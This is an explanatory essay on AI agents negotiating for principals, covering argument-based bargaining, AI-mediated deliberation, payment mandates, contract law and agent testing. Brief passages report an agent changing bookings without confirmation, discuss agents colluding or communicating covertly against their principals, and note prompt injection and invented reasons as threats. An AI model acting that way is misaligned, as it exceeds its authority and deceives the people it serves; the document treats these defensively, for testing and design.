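The case for a standard is stronger for agreement than for allocation, the choice of who gets what. Nearly every negotiation needs an ID for each offer, an expiry time and a rule on what counts as acceptance. A short extension could cover these, and companies could ignore it when their agents only exchange information. Allocation is more contentious. The Nash and egalitarian rules selected different deals for the battery from the same numbers, so a standard that imposed either one would take a decision about fairness away from the parties.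 A field in which the parties name their chosen rule would be better.

A2A already has a process for such an extension. Under the project's rules on *extension and binding governance*, the extension's supporters must show evidence of user interest, commit to maintaining it and win a majority vote of the steering committee. Results from two Llama models are weak evidence for a general standard, so individual industries may develop their own standards first. In advertising, Rijo describes buyers' agents that read the cards of sellers' agents and open tasks with them. A seller's card can list answering a deal proposal as a skill.

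## Exchanging reasons as well as offers

The A2A message in the previous section lets D offer 80E, but it has no field in which D can explain why the data centre wants an evening job. Suppose the reason is that nobody works there at night to restart the job after a power cut. The hospital has technicians on duty all night, and one of them could walk over and restart it. If the hospital promised to do this, running the job at night might lower its value to the data centre by only 5 points, which would make 60N worth 65 to the data centre instead of 40. Compared with 80E, the hospital would gain 10 points and the data centre 15. H and D could not discover this by sending each other only the six labels.

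### When offers alone fail

Agents that exchange only offers can also miss a good deal because one of them has a false belief. Rahwan, Sonenberg and McBurney, in *Bargaining and Argument-based Negotiation*, give the example of a car buyer who values safety at 18 points and cheap spare parts at 12. Paying $10,000 subtracts 10 points. He believes that Volvos offer only safety and Toyotas only cheap parts, so a Volvo is worth 18 − 10 = 8 to him and a Toyota 12 − 10 = 2. If Toyotas are just as safe, a Toyota is worth 18 + 12 − 10 = 20, but he will keep bargaining for the Volvo until somebody tells him that.

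The seller tells him, and he switches to the Toyota. He then asks about a Honda and learns that it is safe, has cheap parts and costs only $8,000, which makes it worth 22. The seller would rather clear her old stock of Toyotas, so she mentions a new $3,000 tax cut on locally built cars, which raises the Toyota's value to 23. Everything she says is true, but she chooses which facts to mention and when.

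Rahwan and colleagues prove that arguments can lead two agents to a deal that is better for both, but can also leave agents worse off, for example when one deceives the other.

Sometimes a party asks for one thing when another would serve its purpose. *An empirical study of interest-based negotiation* (Pasquier, Hollands and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a customer who wants to rent a car for four days but can't afford the seller's lowest price of $300. The seller asks what the car is for, learns that the customer is going to a conference in Sydney, and offers a flight for $250 instead. If the seller makes $100 on the flight, it earns as much as it would have by renting out the car at the opening price of $400.

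In argumentation-based negotiation, agents make offers and can also exchange claims, questions and reasons that change how each of them values the possible deals.

### Kinds of dialogue

The argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe sorted dialogues by what the participants know at the start and what they want. McBurney and Parsons (2009) describe these types in *Dialogue Games for Agent Argumentation*, and we can add examples from the battery case.

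| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | One party asks for something it thinks the other knows | D asks when the hospital's demand peaks |
| Inquiry | The parties look for an answer that none of them has | H and D work out how often night jobs overrun |
| Persuasion | One party tries to get another to accept a claim | D argues that the battery's meter is reliable |
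| Deliberation | The parties decide together what to do | H and D plan who does what if the grid fails |
| Negotiation | The parties divide something scarce | H and D settle the share of the battery |

Walton and Krabbe's sixth type is the quarrel, which replaces a physical fight and which a designer can leave out.

Real conversations mix these types of dialogue. H and D might pause their negotiation to find out how often the job overruns, then return to their offers with a better estimate. A party's motives may also differ from the stated purpose of the dialogue. McBurney and Parsons point out that a party may enter a negotiation only to delay a deal or gather information. D could propose a joint inquiry into the hospital's power supply mainly to learn how badly the hospital needs the battery.

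### Rules for an argument

In a formal dialogue game, the designer fixes which moves the parties may make and when. The usual moves are making a claim, challenging it, justifying it and retracting it. A public record called a commitment store lists the claims each party has made and not retracted. These are commitments to defend a statement, unlike D's commitment to leave the hospital its share of the battery.

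Suppose D wants to reopen 60E, which H has ruled out as too risky. D has heard that the ward has a second feed, a cable from a different substation.

| Speaker | Move | Content | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | Claim | The evening job endangers the ward | Goes into H's store |
| D | Challenge | Why? | H must justify the claim or retract it |
| H | Justify | Under 60E the risk is 0.0015, above the limit | The reason goes into H's store |
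| D | Claim | A second feed protects the ward | Goes into D's store |
| H | Claim | That feed is under repair | Goes into H's store |
| D | Challenge | How do you know? | H must justify the claim or retract it |
| H | Justify | Here is tonight's work order | The work order goes into H's store |
| D | Retract | The second feed protects the ward | Leaves D's store |

McBurney and Parsons list the other rules a game needs, which cover how it starts and ends, who speaks when, and what happens when claims conflict. One common rule forbids a party from contradicting an earlier claim without first retracting it. The philosopher Charles Hamblin, whose work made commitment stores standard, noted that their contents need not match what the speaker believes. An outsider can check the moves using only the public record, as with promises.

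### Which arguments stand

The rules above let H and D argue, but they don't determine who has won. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a way to work that out. An argumentation framework is a pair (Ar, att), in which Ar is a set of arguments and att lists which arguments attack which. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *An introduction to argumentation semantics*, explain how to label each argument "in", "out" or "undecided":

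- An argument is in if all its attackers are out, or if it has none.
- An argument is out if at least one of its attackers is in.
- Any other argument is undecided.

The dispute over 60E has three arguments.

| Argument | Attacker | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A: The evening job endangers the ward | B | In |
| B: A second feed protects it | C | Out |
| C: That feed is under repair | None | In |

C is in because nothing attacks it. C attacks B, so B is out. B was the only attacker of A, so A is in again, even though C is not about the evening job. H should therefore keep refusing 60E.

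Suppose D answers with the argument that the repair crew finished at noon. This argument and C attack each other. Baroni and colleagues describe two ways to handle this kind of conflict. A cautious method leaves both arguments undecided, which makes A and B undecided too. Another method returns two consistent answers, one in which the feed is working and 60E may be safe, and one in which the feed isn't working. For a risk bound, H should use the cautious method and accept 60E only if A is out.

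The labels depend only on which arguments attack which, so if H lies about the repair and D has no reply, the lie is labelled "in". H has a motive to lie, so D is right to ask for the work order. A working feed might bring the risk of 60E below the 0.0008 that the cooling contract leaves. If it did, the Nash rule with the original utilities would select 60E instead of 80E, and the hospital would lose 10 points.

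### Do reasons improve deals?

Pasquier and colleagues tested the idea on simulated agents that misjudged the value of each other's goods by up to 70% in either direction. In half of the 168,200 negotiations in each experiment, the agents could only make offers. In the other half, they could also ask about a goal and suggest a cheaper way to reach it. When both agents could do this, the pair achieved about eight more goals per 100 encounters.

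The benefit depended on the kind of mistake. When both agents overestimated the other's goods, they gained nothing, because they agreed at the first attempt, before asking any questions. Talking did harm in a few cases. When only one agent could give advice, that agent sometimes reached its own goals less often, because its advice gave the other agent new plans to try while the adviser ran out of plans.

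Asking about goals also took more messages, but arguments that explain a refusal can save messages. In *Argumentation- vs. Proposal-based Negotiation*, Först, Rettinger and Nickles had two programs trade coloured tokens over 100 rounds. In one version, the programs could add reasons such as "I can't give you six white tokens, because I have only four".

| | Offers only | Offers and arguments |
|---|---|---|
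| Rounds that ended in agreement | 66 | 79 |
| Average steps per negotiation | 76 | 39 |
| Average statements about who gives what | 113 | 44 |

Giving a reason for refusing a deal also rules out every other deal with the same fault. After ten steps, the programs that used arguments had less than 20% of the possible deals left to consider, while those that didn't still had more than 80%. In the battery case, H could reject 40N by saying that the hospital can't accept a battery risk above 0.0008. This also rules out 40E and 60E, but it reveals a limit the hospital may prefer to keep private.

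There is also some evidence from people. In *Reasoning about Goal Revelation in Human Negotiation*, Dsouza, Gal and colleagues (2013) had 22 people trade coloured chips to move across a board. Each player could see the other's chips but not the square the other was trying to reach. In one version, a player who received an offer could ask what the other's goal was. Across 65 games, the two players together gained an average of 72 points when they could ask and 62 when they couldn't. Sixteen games ended in agreement only when players could ask, and seven only when they couldn't. This is suggestive, but the same few people played many of the games.

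None of these experiments tested what happens when agents lie. The programs of Först and colleagues treated every argument they received as true, and in Dsouza's game the software revealed a player's true goal. Pasquier and colleagues found no easy way for their agents to profit from manipulation, but they couldn't prove that none existed. They list several possible manipulations, including hiding a goal or inventing one. In the battery case, D could invent a reason for the evening job and then ask for something in return for giving the job up.

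### A machine that drafts common ground

Groups of people also exchange reasons before they decide, and this can take a long time. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of how the United States revised its formula for allocating donor kidneys. Patients, doctors and others debated the formula over many rounds of consultation. The result won wide praise, but the process took 20 years.

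In 2024 a team at Google DeepMind published a test of a faster method, which they called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how a group of about five people uses it to discuss a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
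2. One language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks the best ones.
4. The people rank these drafts themselves, and the winner goes back to the group.
5. Each person privately writes a criticism of the winner.
6. The machine drafts new statements that take account of the criticisms, and the people rank those.
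7. The people choose between the first winner and the revised one.

One question takes about 15 minutes. The voting rule prevents nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote and letting a less popular alternative win.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one person in each the mediator, with a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but weren't professionals, and this comparison had no round of criticism. The machine's statements were also longer, at about 126 words compared with 105, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

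The criticisms helped. In three further sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether people simply liked whatever came last, the researchers ran another experiment in which a machine generated some of the new statements without the criticisms. People ranked these lower than the statements that used the criticisms.

The language model behind the 2024 machine is now several generations old, and a current one would probably write better drafts. Better writing may matter less than expected, because Tessler and colleagues found that the simulated vote contributed most to people's approval.

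### Agreement, accuracy and fair representation

People approved of the Habermas Machine's statements, and their views moved closer together after they used it, which didn't happen when they only read each other's opinions. The researchers measured closeness by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 points whether or not the 80% are right. The procedure has no step for checking facts, so five people who all wrongly believe that the second feed is working could approve a well-written statement that it is.

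A review of the field, *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), reports that the machine's statements scored higher than the human ones for fairness. Tessler and colleagues asked 155 outside raters more specific questions. The raters judged the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but their ratings showed no statistically detectable difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority.

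The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to the number of people who held them. The statements revised in response to the round of criticism gave the minority more than its proportional share. Meanwhile, the participants moved towards the majority's position.

Choosing a rule to combine people's preferences is partly a choice about fairness, as it was for H and D. The researchers tried both utilitarian and egalitarian rules in an earlier version of the machine. The 2024 version used rankings instead, partly because people can exaggerate their scores.

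A single statement may be the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that designing a system to maximise consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason for themselves. Volpe notes that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus. Other tools keep disagreement visible. *Habermolt* (2026) explains that Pol.is has participants vote on each other's statements and then shows which groups vote alike. Another method selects several statements in proportion to the opinions in the group. If a fifth of the members share a concern, a list of five statements should include it.

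*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, especially those already sceptical of it. If sceptics stay away, even a fair statement represents only the people who took part.

People's limited time also restricts deliberation, which requires them to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* therefore proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This could let far more people take part, but each representative would have to know its principal's views. The short interviews in Project Swap gave agents only a rough idea of people's tastes in books, and opinions on public policy are probably harder to guess.

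### Debates between language models

AI agents can also reason together about questions of fact. In multi-agent debate, several language models answer a question, read each other's answers and reasons, and revise their own before a vote or a judge decides the final answer. The goal here is accuracy, which agreement among the models can reduce.

Suppose three models each have a 70% chance of being right about whether the second feed is working, and their mistakes are independent. If they vote without talking, the majority is right 78% of the time:

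0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 70% of the time. Their majority answer is right 78% of the time, but they are unanimous only 37% of the time. If they talk first and the other two always adopt the first speaker's answer, they are unanimous every time but right only 70% of the time. Someone who took unanimity as a sign of reliability would therefore trust the less accurate procedure.

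Real models don't copy each other so completely, but the benefit of debate can be small. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with simple voting on seven sets of test questions and found that voting alone produced most of the improvement. A designer should therefore have the models record their answers before they see each other's, and check whether debate beats a vote on those first answers. Debate has the best chance of helping when the models hold different information. If only one model has read the work order, the votes of two that haven't shouldn't outweigh its answer.

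### When rhetoric wins

A skilled arguer can win with a bad case. Opus got better prices than Haiku in Project Deal, and a stronger model may have a similar advantage in arguments. If so, letting agents exchange reasons gives the principal with the better agent another advantage.

Structured moves remove part of that advantage. In Dung's framework, D gains nothing by restating its point about the second feed in ten ways, because the argument about the repair defeats every version. But D could raise ten different points, and any that H had no time to answer would stand. The designer can limit how many claims a party may have open at once and count a claim only after its author has supported it.

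Requiring evidence is more effective, provided the evidence comes from a source the speaker doesn't control. A work order that H typed itself adds little to H's word, but D could check one in the repair firm's system. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested a similar safeguard in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models that had read a story argued for opposite answers to a question about it, before a judge who hadn't read it. Software marked which of their quotations appeared in the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they answered without a debate, and more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. These results are encouraging, but both sides had equally capable advocates and a text to quote from, which a hospital with a weak agent would lack in an argument about next week's weather.

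A neutral mediator can keep the parties from influencing each other directly. In the Habermas Machine, people write in private and the mediator restates their points, so a forceful speaker can't dominate the discussion. This gives the mediator considerable power over the wording. Tessler and colleagues found that bias in the AI didn't explain how people's views shifted, and participants have some control over the mediator through their rankings. If the data centre supplied the mediator for H and D, the hospital would need a similar check, such as the right to reject any summary of its position.

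No matter who mediates, good evidence about the second feed should change H's estimate of the risk under 60E but not the 0.001 limit, which only the hospital's managers may revise.

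## Authority, enforcement and testing

H bargains for the hospital, but only the hospital's managers may change its risk limit. Before the data centre relies on H's acceptance of 80E, it needs to know that the hospital allowed H to accept that deal. The hospital also needs a way to stop H from accepting deals the hospital never approved.

### What an agent may agree to

The hospital can set out H's authority in a mandate, a signed statement of what an agent may do for its principal.

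| Question | The hospital's answer |
|---|---|
| What may H accept without asking? | 80N, 60N or 80E, until 6 p.m. today |
| When must H ask? | When D proposes a new term, such as a payment or help from the hospital's technicians |
| What may H never do? | Accept a battery risk above 0.0008, or change the hospital's limits |
| What must H keep private? | The hospital's utilities, its value for no deal, and the list of deals H may accept |

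The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies this idea to shopping. Google introduced it in 2025 and donated it in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for online authentication, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026). AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* covers purchases that a user approves one by one and purchases that an agent makes alone. Suppose our bicycle buyer wants his agent to buy from a shop while he is away:

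1. The agent drafts an "open" mandate, which lists his limits: either of two bicycles, from a named shop, for at most £95, by Saturday.
2. A program with no language model in it shows him these limits. He approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the program signs the mandate.
3. The agent chooses a bicycle, and the shop sends it a signed order for £85.
4. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for that order. It includes a hash of the order, so nobody can attach it to a different one.
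5. The shop and the payment companies use ordinary code to check the order against the limits.
6. They return signed receipts, which the agent keeps.

The shop receives one mandate covering the goods, and the payment companies receive another covering the money, so the shop doesn't have to see the £95 limit. A shop that processes its own payments might still learn the limit after the sale and use it next time.

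The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model as a potential attacker. The protocol (AP2) limits how much an agent can spend, but doesn't ensure a good price. A manipulated agent could pay £95 for a bicycle that the shop would have sold for £80, but it couldn't pay £900. The checks also depend on clear definitions. AP2 defines the maximum price as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives it as 100.50. If one program reads that number as dollars and another as cents, their limits will differ by a factor of 100.

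AP2 has no built-in limit type for battery deals, but builders can add one by defining its name, format and checking rule. The hospital could then use AP2's method for hiding items in a list. A program adds random text to each permitted deal, hashes each result, and signs the hashes. When H accepts 80E, it reveals only that entry and its random text, and D's software checks that they produce one of the signed hashes. D learns that H may accept 80E but not what else H could have accepted. The hospital can add decoy hashes to hide how many deals are on the list.

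### When to ask and what to keep private

A mandate can't cover every proposal that might come up. The best idea in the previous section was for a hospital technician to restart the data centre's job after a power cut, but H has no authority to promise staff time. Under AP2, a shop that can't tell whether an order meets the user's limits can return an error that brings the user back to decide. H could similarly pause the talks and ask a manager.

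Asking too often defeats the purpose. In *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, Hylak (2026) predicts that people who face endless permission requests will switch them all off. A rough rule is to ask when

chance that the principal would choose differently × loss from the wrong choice > cost of asking.

If the bicycle buyer's agent is 90% sure that he would accept blue instead of red, and a mistake would cost him £10, the expected loss is £1, which isn't worth interrupting a meeting for. The rule doesn't suit decisions that could breach the hospital's risk bound, so H must always refer those to a manager.

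Privacy rules are harder to write down. Hylak would let a roommate's agent find out whether he had recently bought dish soap, but not what his most embarrassing purchase was. Both answers come from the same list of orders, so permission to read the list is too broad. Hylak expects models will have to learn social judgement. A safer first step is to withhold secrets that a negotiator doesn't need. H can bargain with a ranking of the permitted deals while a separate program holds the hospital's exact utilities. This prevents H from revealing those utilities, though it may also make H worse at judging trade-offs.

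*AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) relays an October Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic is studying these questions. Two people said that Anthropic had asked law firms how lawyers press a client's case while keeping the outcome reasonable. A person close to the company said it had explored having users sign a document confirming the agent's task and rules. Anthropic is also reportedly weighing how often an agent should consult its user, and how to make agents suspicious of each other without making them "paranoid". 凤凰网 adds that another source said the work aims to develop "negotiation norms" for models. Anthropic declined to comment, and it may never adopt any of these ideas.

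### What the law settles

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) explains that the common law of agency already covers cases where one person agrees that another will act for them and under their control. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so the law can't simply treat H, the hospital's AI agent, as it would a human representative.

It is fairly settled that a contract doesn't fail merely because programs made it. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no human reviewed their actions or the terms. Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* is one state's version, and 49 states have adopted the rule, according to the law blog profhoffman. The blog discusses a scholar's doubts about whether an AI can have the intention a contract requires, but argues that the AI's mental state is irrelevant under these statutes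 because they treat its actions as those of whoever deployed it.

The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, takes a similar approach in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which the General Assembly endorsed in December 2024. Under the model law, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person using it, even if the outcome was unexpected. This applies to systems that behave unpredictably as well as those that follow fixed rules. The model law takes effect only in countries that enact it.

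The law is less clear about mistakes. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) asks whether a contract binds a user whose agent oversteps its authority, for example by ordering 100 self-heating mugs. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case described in Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce*, programs traded cryptocurrency at 250 times the market rate after a fault. Quoine, which ran the exchange, cancelled the trades and argued that human traders would have noticed the error. The courts treated the programs as "mere machines", looked at what their programmer knew when writing them, and ruled for B2C2. That test is harder to apply to a language model, whose programmers can't foresee most of its decisions.

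In English law, one side's mistake usually doesn't void a contract unless the other side knew about it, as Browne Jacobson's *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law* explains. If only D's software registered the mistake, a court has to decide whether the data centre knew about it. Under an optional article in UNCITRAL's model law, the other party can't rely on an automated system's action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

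Companies can settle some of this beforehand. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft, gives three definitions of an "unexpected outcome". Suppose the hospital and the data centre have a general contract that lets their agents agree to any of the six deals. The hospital's private mandate excludes 40N, but H accepts it by mistake.

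| An outcome is unexpected if it is... | Does H's mistake qualify? |
|---|---|
| Outside the limits in the contract | No, because the contract allows 40N |
| One the parties could not reasonably have expected | Arguable |
| Outside the limits the user set | Yes |

The third definition protects the hospital but puts the data centre, which can't see H's settings, at risk. A hospital that regretted its deal could also invent a limit afterwards. The parties can avoid both problems by agreeing that an acceptance counts only if it comes with a valid signed mandate. UNCITRAL's model law supports this approach, because it gives priority to any procedure the parties have agreed for deciding whose action counts.

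A valid mandate doesn't guarantee that an agent will be loyal. H might stay within its mandate and still accept 80E when another hour of bargaining would have won 60N. Kolt (2026) identifies loyalty as one of the main problems with AI agents, along with their discretion and the information their principals lack. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that computer scientists have neglected both loyalty and the position of third parties who deal with an agent.

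### Proving a breach

Suppose H has accepted 80E, so D now owes the hospital a commitment to take at most 20% of the battery's capacity between 7 p.m. and 7 a.m. If the data centre takes more, the hospital needs this evidence:

| What the hospital has to show | Evidence |
|---|---|
| D made the offer | The offer, with D's digital signature |
| D had authority to make it | The data centre's signed mandate covering 80E |
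| H accepted in time | The acceptance quoting the offer's ID, and D's signed receipt from before 6 p.m. |
| The data centre took over 20% | Readings at 7 p.m. and 7 a.m. from a meter on its supply line |
| The meter was accurate | A recent test certificate from an independent inspector |

If the data centre claims that H released it from the commitment at 9 p.m., it should have to produce a release signed by H, because the hospital can't easily prove that no such message exists.

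The meter must be on the data centre's own line, because a meter on the battery would show how much energy left the battery but not who used it. If the battery holds 2,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh), the data centre is allowed to take up to 400 kWh. If the meter records 440 kWh and is accurate to within 2%, the true figure is at least 431 kWh, which proves a breach. A reading of 405 kWh would not prove one, because the true figure could be as low as 397 kWh.

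A program can watch for breaches by updating the status of each commitment as messages and readings arrive. *The Civilization Framework* (Liu, 2026) proposes that each side record commitments in its own ledger and that both sides sign important changes. Liu argues that the law already makes people responsible for their agents, but that the facts are often hard to establish. The working software so far covers only agents belonging to one person, so nobody has tested the ledgers between opponents.

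AP2's mandates and receipts provide similar evidence for purchases. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says that dispute handlers need to know what the user authorised and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. AP2's records can show both, but they can't show whether the goods arrived complete.

### Deposits, smart contracts and arbitration

Evidence deters a breach only if something follows from it. If a party gains g by breaking a promise and the other side detects a breach with probability q, a penalty F removes the incentive when

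q × F ≥ g.

Suppose the data centre would gain £300 by taking extra power. If the meter catches 90% of breaches, a penalty of £334 is enough to offset that gain on average. If it catches 10%, the penalty must be £3,000, so a better meter may be cheaper for everyone than a larger penalty.

The data centre can deposit the penalty with a third party in advance, so the hospital doesn't have to collect it later. Large deposits tie up money and may deter honest partners who fear an accidental breach. English courts also refuse to enforce a penalty that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects.

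A smart contract, a program that usually runs on a blockchain, can handle the deposit automatically. A blockchain is a record shared by many computers, so neither party can change the program alone. The data centre pays in £3,000 at 6 p.m. At 7 a.m. the program reads the meter and, depending on the reading, returns the money or sends it to the hospital. Under UNCITRAL's model law, a contract isn't invalid merely because its terms are in code or depend on changing data.

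The program cannot check whether a meter reading is true, so whoever controls the meter can control where the money goes. The program also keeps following its code when circumstances change. If H releases the data centre at 9 p.m. but nobody programmed the contract to accept releases, the data centre loses its deposit for doing something the hospital allowed.

Such cases need an arbitrator, a third party whose decision both sides agree to accept. Before the night begins, H and D's principals should name the arbitrator, the records the arbitrator may see and a deadline for the decision. The smart contract can hold the deposit if either side objects within a day. AP2 leaves dispute resolution to others.

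None of these remedies restores power to a hospital ward. When a breach would cause serious harm, it is better to make it impossible, for example with a switch that disconnects the data centre once it has taken 400 kWh. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Programme Thesis* (2026) calls a verifiable restriction of this kind a credible commitment. The hospital still has to inspect the switch, but it no longer has to rely on the data centre's fear of a penalty.

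### Why one quiet night proves almost nothing

The hospital can check the 20% limit in the morning, but it can't check the risk bound that way. If the chance of an interruption is exactly 0.001, the power stays on all night 99.9% of the time. If the chance is ten times as high, the power still stays on 99% of the time, so one night without an interruption does little to distinguish the two cases.

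The 3,000 quiet nights that the hospital would need for 95% confidence come from finding the smallest number n that a system with a risk of exactly 0.001 would have at most a 5% chance of getting through:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

The calculation assumes that the nights are independent and the risk stays the same. Thirty nights in one heatwave provide less evidence than thirty spread across the year, and the count may have to start again after a new battery is installed or the computing job changes.

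A system that meets the bound can still fail this test. If its true risk is 0.0009, it has about a 7% chance of getting through 2,995 nights without an interruption. If its risk is 0.0001, the chance is 74%. One interruption during a year does not prove that the risk was too high either, because a system exactly at the limit has a 31% chance of at least one.

This is another reason for the hospital to make D promise something a meter can check each night, and to leave engineers to estimate the overall probability, since they can operate a switch 3,000 times in a few days.

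### Tests before use

Before using H in real negotiations, the hospital should test it against many opponents, including hostile ones. Six measures cover the main ways it could fail.

| Measure | What to record | A recent result |
|---|---|---|
| Valid messages | Share of messages that follow the protocol, including under pressure | In Sikaroudi's tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed bookings without confirmation in 29 of 128 runs |
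| Joint gain | Total gain as a share of the most available, in a common unit | Albayaydh and Zhao's stronger Llama model reached 83.5% with a fixed format |
| Gap between agents | Change in a principal's result when only the model changes | About 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1 in Project Swap, according to Colliander |
| Private limits | How well an observer can guess a limit from the messages | One agent in Vaccaro's competition got opponents to reveal offers they would make, but this gives no general rate |
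| Hidden instructions | Share of attempts that cause a forbidden disclosure or acceptance | No general rate, but Liu measured a related weakness to false claims |
| Collusion | How often agents cooperate at their principals' expense | No comparable result |

In Project Swap, replacing Haiku with Opus made six times as much difference as switching between ruthless and considerate instructions. Project Deal showed that people may not notice when they have the weaker agent, so a designer has to measure the difference directly.

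To test whether H gives away private limits, the hospital can run the same negotiation many times, giving H one of two secret limits each time. An observer who reads only the messages then guesses which limit H had. If the observer is right half the time, H has revealed nothing useful. Every bargainer reveals something, since a seller who accepts £80 shows that her limit is no higher. A fair test therefore compares H with a simple program that only makes offers.

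Liu's experiment tested false claims rather than hidden instructions. One leading model answered 53 questions under varying conditions, in 1,908 trials. When the model saw an incorrect claim before answering and couldn't check it, it adopted the claim in 54.2% of its answers. When it could check fully, the rate was 4.2%. When it couldn't check but recorded its own answer before seeing the claim, the rate was 31.6%, though the prompts also differed in length. Liu treats the results as exploratory because a planned check on the model's use of tools failed. They still support giving H a way to verify what D tells it, and having H record its own estimate before hearing D's claim.

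If H resists 100 attempts at manipulation in testing, its true failure rate could still be about 3%. A real opponent will also repeat whatever works, so an average over random attempts understates the danger. The hospital should test the separate program that checks H's messages as thoroughly as it tests H, because that program has to work when the model fails.

Testing for collusion is the least developed kind of testing. Two agents might settle quickly to finish their task, or several bidders' agents might keep their bids low at the seller's expense. ARIA's thesis lists hidden communication among AI agents' possible abilities, so reading their messages may not be enough. A tester can replace one agent with a different model and see whether the principals' results improve, then check each agent's report to its principal against the record.

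Anthropic has suggested that agents may eventually need certification, according to Colliander. Its researchers point out that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. They would also test whether an agent has understood its client. The hospital can do this on a small scale by holding back a few questions and checking H's predictions against its managers' choices.

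### Scaling Trust

ARIA is funding a larger version of such tests. Its *Scaling Trust* describes a programme of nearly £50 million to help AI agents coordinate securely on people's behalf. The main part of the programme is the Arena, a physical site in the UK where agents will run organisations in a small economy, making payments, operating machines and selling real products. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, while others will earn rewards for finding weaknesses. ARIA had planned to launch the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to open it in early 2027.

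The programme also pays for open-source tools and basic research. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for Proposals* (2026) offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million for projects lasting 3 to 18 months. The thesis divides the tools' work into four steps: finding out what a user requires, negotiating a shared policy, choosing a secure procedure to carry it out, and reporting back in a form the user can check. Its examples include a delivery vehicle whose agent pays residents' agents a small fee for polluting their street, and a lender that proves it has deleted a customer's financial history after making a decision.

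ARIA believes it can make progress on coordination separately from alignment (getting agents to follow people's preferences), even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents. This is plausible for signatures, meters and deposits, which work the same way whatever an agent wants. It is less plausible for the first of the four steps, because if H misunderstands what the hospital needs, secure tools will help it sign and enforce the wrong deal.

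The thesis also leaves open whether two agents can safely negotiate in natural language or whether designers should restrict what the agents may send. The Arena could provide evidence if its organisers run the same trades with and without such restrictions, and include attackers in both cases.
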